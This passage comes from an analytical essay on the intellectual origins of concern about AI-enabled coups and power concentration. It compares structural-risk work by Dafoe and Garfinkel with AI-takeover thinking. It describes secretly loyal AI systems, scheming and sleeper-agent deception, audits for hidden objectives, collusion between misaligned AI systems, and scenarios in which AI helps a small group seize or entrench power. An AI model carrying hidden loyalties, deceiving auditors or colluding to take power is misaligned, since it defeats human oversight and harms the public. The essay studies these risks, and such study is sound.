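Later in the chapter, Dafoe treats civilian control of the military as a principal trying to direct an agent, and gives the example of the Kennedy administration's struggles with the Joint Chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He predicts that remote and autonomous weapons will let commanders carry out orders without going through officers, who might object to shooting civilians. He compares this to the way ambassadors and ship captains lost much of their independence because of the telegraph and radio. He also cites Edward Luttwak's 1968 work on the value of information in a coup, since success often depends on when the incumbent learns of the attempt.

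These passages contain much of the coup argument. Armies are agents that civilians control imperfectly, officers who object can restrain a commander, and autonomous weapons make those officers unnecessary. But the passages are in different parts of the chapter, and Dafoe did not combine them into a story about someone seizing a state.

The chapter also complicates the claim that the coup concern came from *structural* thinking in particular. Citing the 2019 article, Dafoe uses "structural risk" for competition that pushes people to cut corners. He puts authoritarianism in a different cluster of risks and brings up coups under control and alignment. His 2018 passage on totalitarianism predates the 2019 article by about six months. If the coup concern has a source here, it is Dafoe's wider work on AI and politics, which included structural risk.

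### Garfinkel on automation and democracy

Garfinkel, whose doubts about the classic argument helped start the reappraisal of 2018 and 2019, set out the economic side of the case in February 2021. He argued that democracy would probably recede within the next several centuries, if humans still existed.

Garfinkel began with the historical record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the normal form of government. Democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred years, and many trends of that length have later reversed. Several small Greek states were close to being democracies for a couple of centuries before the trend died out, and witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and collapsed over a similar period. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer, so the record does not show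 that democracy will fail, but Garfinkel thought it ruled out strong optimism.

He then turned to a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy had spread when it did. They argue that elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and living under policies that ordinary people prefer. Elites resist less when they fear those policies less or fear a revolt more.

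Industrialisation changed both fears. A landed aristocrat has reason to fear voters, because a government can easily divide up an estate and the owner can't take it abroad. Dividing up a car factory is likely to reduce its output, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Incomes also tend to be less polarised in industrial societies, so there may be less demand for extreme redistribution. Moderate redistribution can even benefit elites, since tax-funded schools give them educated workers.

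Meanwhile, revolt became more dangerous for rulers. People in cities could more easily gather in crowds that threatened the centres of power. Mass armies gave weapons to commoners, who could also demand political concessions before agreeing to serve. Long supply chains meant that unrest in one place could cause economic damage in many others.

Garfinkel worried that automation would undo this. If machines can do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, a strike does not hurt the owners and a refusal to serve in the army does not weaken the state. If machines can also suppress protests, elites have much less reason to fear a revolt. They would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large share of the population might depend on welfare and vote for radical redistribution, and educating these people would no longer contribute to economic growth. Garfinkel describes the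 present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy.

Garfinkel estimated, on certain assumptions, a roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in a proper democracy in a thousand years than do today. He thought the historical record alone made a major decline more likely than not. He was less sure about the economics. Such theories are hard to confirm, and he acknowledged that this one ignores culture and cannot explain many historical cases by itself. One reader replied that he would stay closer to 50% until someone had checked how often two-century trends reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that a rough database of such trends would help.

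### From ruling classes to a single ruler

The coup report starts from a similar premise, but applies it to different people and over a much shorter period.

| Step | Garfinkel's argument, 2021 | The coup report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the powerful need | Industrial elites need workers and soldiers, and fear crowds | All rulers, including dictators, need soldiers, officials and workers |
| What AI replaces | Nearly all human labour, and perhaps the policing of protests | Soldiers, officials and AI researchers, and eventually most other workers |
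| What ordinary people lose | The ability to strike, revolt or resist conscription | The same, and the ability to refuse an unlawful order |
| Who gains | Elites as a class | One person or a small group, who may later discard their own supporters |
| How power shifts | Elites lose their reasons to share it | Someone seizes it with the help of AI |
| When | Over centuries | Possibly once AI surpasses human experts, which many researchers think plausible within five or ten years |

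Each argument can apply largely without the other. Suppose robots do all the work and fighting in a country, but hundreds of rival owners control them. Garfinkel's worry would apply in full, since the owners would not need anybody else, yet no single owner would have an army large enough to take over. If only the army were automated, citizens could strike and factory owners would need them, so much of the economic support for democracy would remain. A commander whom the robots obeyed could still seize the government quickly, though he might have trouble running the country afterwards.

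Besides the premise about labour, the coup argument therefore has to assume that somebody can decide whom the machines obey and that nobody else can notice or stop it in time. Garfinkel didn't need either assumption, because in his argument elites can lose interest in democracy without anyone plotting against it.

Davidson's argument most closely resembles Garfinkel's when he talks about history. In an April 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the Industrial Revolution had helped democracy to emerge because countries benefited from having a well-educated, free population. He expected AI to reverse this, and added that democracy was more the exception than the rule across history. Garfinkel's case also combined the long record of dictatorship with the economic change that interrupted it.

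Dafoe had made nearly the same point in 2022. He wrote that national power and wealth had come to depend on educated, free citizens who supported the state, and that AI could end this two-hundred-year trend by reducing both the value of human labour and governments' need for public support.

Others have used the premise to reach a conclusion that doesn't involve a coup. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, reports his view that democracy arose from competitive pressure and not from moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that AI able to do all human work would inevitably leave humanity without power. This conclusion is closer to Garfinkel's forecast than to Davidson's, and it suggests that by the mid-2020s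 the premise about labour was fairly common among people who worried about AI.

Evidence for the premise comes mostly from the past. Industrialised countries are more likely to be democracies, but Garfinkel's caveat about culture applies, and no country has yet had an economy and an army that could run without people. Research on present-day automation addresses the narrower question of how exposure to it relates to political preferences. Dafoe's agenda cites a study of survey data from 17 European countries from 2002 to 2012, in which people with more automatable jobs were more likely to support redistribution. Another study, of 15 European democracies, linked exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties, and a third found a similar correlation with support for Donald Trump across American electoral districts in 2016.

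These studies suggest that automation changes what voters want, which gives some support to Garfinkel's prediction about redistribution. They can't show whether a government that no longer needed its voters would keep listening to them. Oil states affected by the resource curse are a closer comparison, and they partly test the claim about economic leverage. But because their governments still need soldiers, they provide almost no test of the claim that a ruler with machines could do without human obedience altogether.

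### Competition and monopoly

Researchers on both AI-enabled coups and structural risk expect competition to rush people into using AI. Davidson and colleagues think armed forces will automate because they fear falling behind their rivals. The researchers describe this as partly a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in response. In 2018, Dafoe listed both democracy and safety among the values people would be tempted to sacrifice in a race for AI.

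In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe roughly estimates how much risk a leader might be tempted to accept in a race. He models the race as a war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player's average bid is a third of the prize's expected value. By this reasoning, if a leader thinks winning would be as large an improvement on the present as the present is on a nuclear war, the leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

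Dafoe thought real leaders might go further, because they could be overconfident or feel that their honour was at stake, and would be playing the game for the first time. The model concerns war, but it also bears on coups, because a government willing to run risks of that size is unlikely to delay its robot army just because one of its own generals might misuse it.

Both literatures also include the view that AI may favour a monopoly. Developing a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, which gives large firms an advantage. Dafoe added in 2018 that better AI attracts more customers, whose data can make the AI better still. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' models were also fairly similar, and that these conditions tend to produce a natural monopoly, where one company serves the whole market. He compared this to chip manufacturing, where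 only Taiwan's TSMC could still make the most advanced chips.

However, Dafoe and Davidson worry about different consequences of monopoly. Dafoe discussed it mainly as a source of inequality, and expected the public to demand a share of the monopolists' wealth. Davidson worries that it could lead to exclusive access to the best AI systems. An ordinary monopoly would not, because a monopolist usually makes money by selling its best product, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a single AI project with no competitors would have less incentive to share its best systems.

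Dafoe noted in 2022 that there is also a tendency in the opposite direction, because information is hard to keep secret. Sometimes a competitor can catch up much faster just from learning that something is possible. An employee who is willing to talk can also take business secrets and files out of the company. This would make exclusive access harder to maintain, at least while a company still had human employees.

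### People in common

Dafoe's 2018 agenda and the coup report have people in common. Dafoe thanked Rose Hadshar in the agenda, and she later co-wrote the report. Both works acknowledge Owen Cotton-Barratt, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Helen Toner. Dafoe thanked Shulman specifically for material in the passage on AI advisers and lie detection, and Shulman later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. Finnveden also co-wrote the coup report.

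The institutions overlap too. According to the coup report, Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 2018 Dafoe borrowed his standard for "transformative" AI from an essay Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy. The standard is that the AI causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forethought, which published the coup report, is based in Oxford, where Dafoe's centre was.

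The coup report came from people who had long been close to those writing about AI and political power, and it would be surprising if they had heard none of those ideas. But the agenda's acknowledgements also include Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did the most to develop the classic argument about superintelligence. AI governance and AI safety were small fields with many of the same members, so a shared list of names could be evidence that the coup concern grew out of either one.

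### Resemblance and influence

The 2019 article is less likely than Dafoe's other work to be a source of the coup concern. Zwetsloot and Dafoe touched on monopoly and the displacement of workers, which later became part of the background to the coup argument. But they did not discuss coups, and the harms they described typically had no culprit, unlike a coup, which someone orders.

The influence of the 2019 article is sometimes easy to establish. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a colleague, credits earlier work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe as the direct source of most of its points. It also thanks Garfinkel for a conversation and Dafoe for feedback on a related piece. When Garfinkel published his argument about democracy, he thanked Dafoe for conversations about the political impact of AI. These acknowledgements are good evidence that ideas passed between the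 people named in them.

The coup report has no comparable acknowledgement. Davidson and colleagues cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) for the claim that even dictators depend on others, and Singh for soldiers' refusal to assist in coups. Their reference list includes nothing by Dafoe, Zwetsloot or Garfinkel.

The missing citations don't rule out Dafoe's influence, because researchers absorb many ideas from conversations they never cite. In 2020 Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written results, such as expertise and a larger network of researchers. If he is right, a reference list is a poor measure of his influence. But influence of this kind is also hard to disprove, since almost any later work by someone in the network could count as an example of it.

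A common source would explain much of the resemblance equally well. Political scientists had studied why rulers need cooperation long before anyone worried about robot armies. Dafoe drew on Luttwak, Garfinkel on Acemoglu and Robinson, and Davidson and colleagues on Svolik and Singh. Anyone who read that literature and then imagined AI replacing soldiers could have reached the same conclusion independently. The parallel between Davidson's remarks about the Industrial Revolution and the earlier arguments is less likely to be a coincidence, because the groups had many people in common. But Duvenaud's version shows how widely that idea had spread.

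The case that the coup concern grew out of structural thinking is much stronger for its political background than for the coup itself. Dafoe and Garfinkel had explained why it would matter if rulers stopped needing people, and Dafoe had seen that autonomous weapons could remove a check on commanders. But their arguments about democracy don't involve secret loyalty, which looks much more like the older fear of a machine that conceals its goals.

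## The case that it grew out of fears of AI takeover

Secret loyalty is the most obvious idea that the coup argument shares with older fears about superintelligence, but there may be others. People in AI safety had spent years thinking about how an AI system might seize power for itself. By asking what would happen if a similar system seized power for a person, they could have arrived at much of the coup argument without drawing on work on structural risk.

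### Two threats in three steps

Davidson and colleagues drew this parallel themselves. When they released their report in April 2025, they reduced each threat to three steps.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

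The important change is in the second step. In the takeover story, developers fail to make the AI do what they intend, while in the coup story they may succeed completely. The danger is then that too few people decide what the AI should do. The third step differs in who holds power afterwards, but the seizure could look much the same. Davidson and colleagues thought most of their coup scenarios would also work as takeover scenarios. They suggested that researchers could learn how an AI might take over by working out how a person would use one to stage a coup, because there is already a large literature on coups.

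In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson compared AI takeover with AI-enabled coups for each route to power. The two are much alike when the army is automated, since machines that do all the fighting could seize power for themselves or for somebody else. Building a new force in secret is easier with a human accomplice, who can set up organisations, buy military equipment and push automation through over other people's objections. The two differ most in an executive coup, because no country would accept an AI as president. An AI that started down this route would eventually have to switch to another.

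Davidson also thought AI systems from different companies were more likely to conspire in a takeover than in a coup. If one company tries to align its AI and fails, a rival has quite possibly failed too, and the two misaligned systems could make a deal. A secret loyalty in one company's AI is much weaker evidence that a rival's AI has one too. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a secretly loyal system could make a deal with a misaligned one, and Davidson agreed. But if alignment is fairly easy, a second company's AI would probably be honest and could be used to check the first. Competition between developers would therefore be a better defence against coup plotters than against misalignment.

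Davidson called secret loyalties "strictly more plausible, technically speaking" than scheming (also called deceptive misalignment). A scheming AI would have to acquire its hidden goal by accident and conceal it without help, whereas a plotter could work hard on instilling and hiding the goal. This seems right about technical difficulty, but it doesn't make a coup more likely than an AI takeover, because a coup also needs someone who wants to seize power and can have the loyalty inserted unnoticed.

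The parallel is good evidence that Davidson and colleagues saw the connection by 2025, but weaker evidence that they started from it. Davidson told AXRP that he posts nearly all his research on LessWrong, a forum where many people are interested in these risks. Anyone trying to interest them in a new problem has a reason to emphasise its resemblance to AI takeover, wherever the idea came from.

### What the reference list shows

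In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2022 paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the concern that misaligned AI could seize power. The footnote explains that the risk of a coup exists whether or not people learn to align AI. Almost any report on the subject would need a footnote like this to distinguish coups from AI takeover, so it shows little more than familiarity with the older literature.

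Other citations are better evidence, because the coup argument uses the ideas in them. Davidson and colleagues draw a "close analogy" between secret loyalty and scheming, citing Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. They cite the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments to show that developers can already train AI to deceive. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden co-wrote, supports their claim that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler who controlled only one country might still face interference from others, unless locked-in treaties forbade it.

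Davidson and colleagues' proposals for detecting secret loyalties also come from alignment research. The proposals build on a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, which tested whether teams of auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The study was meant to help with goals that emerge by accident, but Davidson and colleagues think its methods apply even more directly to goals that somebody has planted.

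On politics, the paper cites a dataset by Powell and Thyne on the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and several studies of how elected leaders remove the checks on their own power. Its reference list therefore suggests that the coup argument draws on alignment research for its account of the machines and on political science for its account of the seizure of power.

The absence of Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Garfinkel from the list is most significant where their work would have been useful. To explain why armies would rush to automate, Davidson and colleagues cite three works on military competition and the security dilemma, but not Dafoe, who had written about the subject. To explain why a government funded by AI might neglect its citizens, they cite the political scientist Michael Ross on the resource curse and Luke Drago's 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse*, although Garfinkel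 had written about something close to this. Davidson and colleagues probably weren't working from either man's texts when they wrote these passages.

A missing citation cannot show where they first came across an idea. Researchers usually cite whatever best supports the sentence they are writing. For a claim about arms races, that is more likely to be a specialist work than an agenda for AI governance.

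### The return of the intelligence explosion

The strongest point in favour of the takeover account is that Davidson and colleagues assume a version of the sudden jump in AI capabilities that Bostrom described. They rely on an intelligence explosion to give one project's leaders exclusive access to the best AI. The reappraisals of 2018 and 2019 had questioned Bostrom's jump, and several people who worried about AI had tried to argue for their concerns without it.

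Bostrom had told much the same story, except that the AI itself might end up with the advantage. The newer version is less abrupt than some older ones, since a large AI workforce makes progress over months. But in both arguments, the explosion explains why other people's AI would not stop the one seizing power.

AI companies ordinarily have a new model for months before they release it. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first three months of 2024 and released it that June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when the coup report came out the following April. Delays like these give a company's staff only a modest advantage at the usual pace of progress, but in an intelligence explosion they could put the staff years ahead of everyone else.

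The argument resembles Bostrom's even more closely when it is extended from one country to the world. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might be to seize the United States first and then use its lead in AI. He cited Carl Shulman's comparison with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces about 25% of world output.

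A 25% share of world output can't grow eightfold, so it is easier to compare each country's output with the rest of the world's. Britain's ratio rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of about 8.6. The same growth would take the United States from 1:3 to nearly 3:1, or about 74% of world output. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and the calculation assumes that AI would give its leading country a similar advantage before others caught up. Davidson also mentioned the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that the leading country could dominate without attacking anyone, by being the first to capture the sun's energy in space.

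Davidson and colleagues reply that their analysis does not depend on one project being dominant. They think company executives or senior officials could still use their positions to seize power if several companies had similarly capable AI. They accept that a single project would make the risk significantly higher, because nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems, and the government and armed forces would depend on one supplier. They also point out that a large lead need not come from an intelligence explosion. A government could merge the leading projects and end up years ahead of its competitors. A leading company could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals, or sabotage them.

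This reply works better for heads of state than for company leaders. A president with an obedient robot army does not need better AI than everyone else, but rivals with capable AI are one of the main obstacles for a company leader plotting a coup. The company route therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the reappraisals had questioned, while the presidential route can do without it. The presidential route also has no close counterpart in the takeover story. If the two routes have different origins, an account that traces the whole concern to a single origin will be wrong about one of the routes.

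### From decisive advantage to a single project

In 2014 Bostrom discussed how a project run by people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to take control of the world, so the idea of a human group using superintelligence to rule was available from the start. That same year, the economics commentator Noah Smith argued in a blog post that AI might end "people power", because rulers would stop needing people first as soldiers and later as workers. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that he probably first came across the idea in this post. Smith's post complicates both accounts, since it contains the political premise of the coup argument and predates the scheme of accident, misuse and structure by five years.

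Two documents from early 2018 considered what people might do with AI. In February, 26 researchers, including Dafoe and Garfinkel, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered threats to digital, physical and political security. In April, seven years before the coup report, OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI, published a charter promising to avoid enabling uses of AI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Davidson and colleagues cite neither document, so their references provide no more evidence that the coup report grew out of these texts than that it grew out of Dafoe's agenda.

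The connection to events in 2024 is much firmer. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues cite it on how many AI workers a company could run, how AI might speed up its own development, and how much the largest computing clusters might cost. They also cite it as an example of US calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI". A congressional commission made a similar call that November.

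Davidson said in his interview that people had two main reasons for wanting a single project. It might protect the most capable models from foreign thieves, and it would stop rival developers from racing each other, which could make AI safer. But whoever ran the project would have no competitors. Davidson and Hadshar examined the question in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, and the coup report advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The report's fictional plotter, Nathan Reeves, runs a merged project of this kind.

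This is some of the best historical evidence for the takeover account. Some people favoured the remedy partly because they feared misaligned AI, and it was then natural to ask what the people managing it might do. But the debate was also about competition with China and about races that tempt developers to neglect safety, both of which had been central to thinking about structural risk since 2018.

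After April 2025 the concern spread quickly among people who already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute released an interview with Davidson in July, and AXRP released one in August. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, thought many of his listeners did technical alignment research. Davidson urged them to adapt methods designed for accidental misalignment to cases where someone was deliberately hiding a loyalty, and said very few people had worked on this.

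The subject had broadened by that December, when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Hadshar about "extreme power concentration", in which a small elite comes to control the world's main political and economic decisions. Hadshar wanted people to pay attention to gradual changes as well as deliberate power grabs, and she noted that there were centuries of thinking about checks and balances to draw on. This broader concern is closer to Garfinkel's worry than the coup report was. But a concern can become more structural over time, so its later form is weak evidence about its origin.

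In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to its own staff and selected outside organisations. Some people who had followed the coup debate thought this made hacking a more immediate route to power. The restriction, imposed for safety, was a mild and fairly short case of exclusive access. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

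### Why the question came late

If Bostrom and Smith had supplied the main ideas by 2014, it is odd that so few people worked on coups for the next ten years. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this was partly because people who thought about superhuman AI mostly expected it to be very hard to align, so an AI takeover seemed more likely than a human one. They also thought an AI takeover would be worse. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and do nothing of value with the future, whereas even a selfish human ruler would have far more resources than one person could use, and might do something good with the rest. Davidson thought that comparison was more complicated than it looked. He added that talk of human power grabs could easily turn into accusations against particular people, while almost everyone can agree that humanity should stay in control of AI.

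He was more optimistic about alignment than many of his colleagues. He thought AI would most likely be fairly easy to align, with small problems along the way, and said this had made him relatively more interested in human power grabs. The conversation with Wiblin also starts by supposing that people have largely solved the alignment problem.

This is probably the best piece of testimony for the takeover account. It describes someone who kept much of the older picture, including very capable AI, rapid progress and possible permanent control, but changed his mind about how likely alignment was to fail. If the AI will do what it is told, the obvious next question is who will instruct it. But Dafoe's problem of constitution design had raised nearly the same question in 2020, so the question belongs to both lines of thought.

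Davidson credited Shulman, who he said had been talking about the issue for a few years, and Finnveden, to whom he attributed anything sensible in the interview. He also mentioned a related field that studied how AI might strengthen authoritarian rule and undermine democracy, but he said it was mostly not about power grabs. That field includes much of what Dafoe and Garfinkel wrote about. Davidson did not describe his own work as part of it, though Wiblin had asked who else was working on the problem, not where the idea came from.

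His career also supports this view. Filan introduced him as a researcher who had worked on AI takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and had more recently turned to coups. The institutional evidence is less clear. Davidson told AXRP that Forethought hoped to become a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and directed, but Garfinkel also worked at that institute.

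### Citations, people and arguments

The citations support the takeover account, but only for part of the coup argument. Davidson and colleagues cite research on scheming, lock-in and hidden objectives, and cite nothing by the three people who mainly developed the structural account. Their political claims come from specialists on coups and democratic decline, whose work belongs to neither account.

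Davidson's description of how he became interested in AI-enabled coups also fits the takeover account better, though the overlap in acknowledgements and employers fits either. His description is one author's recollection, given in answer to a question about why others had neglected the subject, and Finnveden and Hadshar may have come to it differently.

Secret loyalty, the intelligence explosion and the path from controlling one country to controlling the world all have close precedents in the literature on AI takeover. The claim that rulers need people, but that AI would end that need, has closer precedents in the work of Dafoe, Garfinkel and Smith. Current evidence suggests that people who were used to thinking about AI takeover most likely put a human in the AI's place, then needed political science to explain how a human would succeed. Structural thinking may have made that political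 question familiar to them, but nothing they have published shows that it did.

Early drafts and correspondence could settle much of this, especially Shulman's and Finnveden's notes from before 2024. The takeover account would be right about the origin if the first versions started from an aligned superintelligence and the question of who controlled it, while the structural account would be right if they started from soldiers and workers losing their leverage and superintelligence was added later to make the danger more urgent. Shulman's recollections would be particularly useful, because Davidson named him as someone who had raised the issue years earlier, and Dafoe had thanked him in 2018 for material on AI and politics.

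## Whether the danger lies in the plotter or in the conditions

An AI-enabled coup seems to be misuse, because somebody chooses to use AI to seize a state. Davidson and colleagues use the word when they advise AI developers to enforce "rules against AI misuse". A coup also depends on conditions created mostly by people who aren't plotting anything, since a general or an executive can only attempt one if AI systems will obey him and other people can't stop him. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished structural risk from misuse by asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one agent had behaved better. For coups, the answer depends on whether the danger is a particular plot or the chance that somebody will eventually attempt one.

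### Removing one plotter

In the coup report's fictional story, Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project and makes its systems secretly loyal to himself. If he had been content with his job, there would have been no coup, since no other character is trying to take over the state. Under the test, this is misuse, and several of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose are standard for misuse. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and suggest requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without safeguards. Both measures limit what a person with bad motives can get hold of.

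Leaders' motives have mattered in the past. George Washington chose not to seek a third term, and most later presidents followed his example. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader who cared about preventing future tyranny might similarly refuse personally loyal AI systems to avoid setting a precedent. That refusal could protect the country long after the leader left office.

The structural view starts from the fact that if Reeves resigned, his successor would inherit the same authority, the same shortage of human colleagues and the same lead over outside testers. The history of coups also suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues cite findings that coups are rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. Those countries may have somewhat more ruthless officers, but that is unlikely to explain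 most of the difference.

Circumstances can also create the motive for a coup. The coup report says some plotters may start out wanting only moderate power, and others may come to believe that not seizing power would lead to catastrophe. A leader might not consider a coup until a superintelligent adviser without safeguards pointed out that it was the best way to achieve his goals and offered a plausibly deniable plan. In another of the report's fictional examples, a company replaces all its employees with AI and builds a huge base of factories and robots. Its chief executive orders the robots to build an army of drones only when the government tries to break up the company.

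Davidson and colleagues hope that keeping opportunities for a coup from arising could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could remove the safeguards. That would work only if most would-be plotters are opportunists, and there is little evidence about how many are.

Both views can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that over thirty years ten people hold positions from which an AI-enabled coup would work, and each independently has a 5% chance of attempting one. The chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Replacing one of them with someone who would never try lowers it only to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, so by the one-agent test this is mostly a structural risk. Now suppose instead that one of the original ten is already plotting and has a 90% chance of going through with it. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 94%, and replacing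 the plotter lowers it to about 37%, so most of the risk comes from one agent.

The fewer people who could stage a coup, the more the risk depends on their characters. If only one person is ever able to stage one, removing that person cuts the risk from 5% to zero. But merging AI projects to reduce the number of possible plotters would be a poor safeguard, because whoever ran the merged project would have a better chance of success and probably more temptation to try.

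### Concentration without a seizure

Power could also end up with a few people without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, examined how in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A coup in one country would not concentrate power to this extreme, since even the most powerful government makes only some of the world's important decisions today. Hadshar describes three dynamics that could, probably in combination.

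Power grabs are the first. They include seizing control of a company as well as a state.

The second is economic. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even a billionaire has trouble turning money into work today, because people have particular skills, may refuse a job they find abhorrent, and are hard to coordinate in large organisations. With AI, the owner could pay for more copies until computing power ran out. Large projects would need far fewer people than the 130,000 the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, or the 1.5 million who run Amazon. Most people would meanwhile lose their ability to work, the one valuable thing that nobody can confiscate from them.

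In the extreme case, a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. 80,000 Hours calls this speculative, with good reason. No company earns as much as 1% of world output today, and one that did would have to grow 99-fold relative to the rest of the world to equal it.

Hadshar calls the third dynamic epistemic interference, meaning that people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it. This is her answer to the objection that almost everybody would want to stop extreme concentration of power, because they would have to notice it in time to do so. Powerful people could keep their AI secret or use it to manipulate legislators. Interference can also happen without anyone intending it, if change is too fast to follow or if a company carelessly trains an AI adviser that ends up favouring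 the company. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three dynamics.

Her main scenario combines them. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its competitors follow within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

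By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI, which together would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens consult their AI advisers, most of which Apex or Paradox made, and hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal quietly fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council but do not need to.

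The scenario does include wrongdoing, since Apex's systems subtly favour Apex throughout and its executives end up steering the council towards their own vision of the future. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether anyone ordered the original bias. The bias is misuse if an executive ordered it, and an accident in the 2019 sense if it came from careless training. New, more scrupulous executives in 2032 might have used their influence less, but they would still have had it, because the council depended on their company for information and the government depended on AI companies for revenue.

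Hadshar described a less dramatic version to 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Soldiers never surround a parliament, and most people may be getting richer.

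### When nobody needs the public

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) concentrates on the incentives behind such an outcome. They extend the resource curse to AI, arguing that states and companies will invest less in ordinary people once AI earns most of their money. They add to the older arguments about democracy by describing how this might begin inside companies. Firms first stop hiring junior staff and then automate upwards, until only a few people at the top remain. Each decision could be a sensible way to save money, and no manager has to want the public to lose power.

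Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, partly because it had strong institutions before it found any. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, its effects will also depend partly on the institutions that receive it. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so it is an imperfect guide to a state that needed them for almost nothing.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further, arguing that even the people at the top might lose control. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them tied to human needs even when nobody is steering. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output,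 and payment for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and they would also lose their influence as consumers unless there were extensive redistribution.

Four pressures could bring this about. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Owners can copy an AI system cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, while AI labour has few equivalent costs. And once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes replacing people easier.

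Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people, but an automated regime might survive.

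This risk is almost entirely structural. A chief executive who refused to automate would lose out to one who automated, so replacing the chief executive would change almost nothing.

| Account | Who ends up with power | Does anyone have to plan it? | Effect of replacing one leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Yes, though perhaps only late on | Large for a plot under way, small if many others could try |
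| Oversight Council | Executives of the leading AI companies | Not at first | Modest, because the successor inherits the same influence |
| Intelligence curse | States and companies that earn money from AI | No | Small |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly AI systems, with no human in charge | No | Almost none |

The first and last rows conflict on whether people can keep control of very capable AI. In Davidson's scenario, the plotter's machines reliably do what he wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee closely, so that a great deal of power passes to the machines. If a few people can keep AI obedient, they could presumably order it to prevent that loss of power from happening to them. If they can't, a successful coup might only let them keep control for longer than everyone else.

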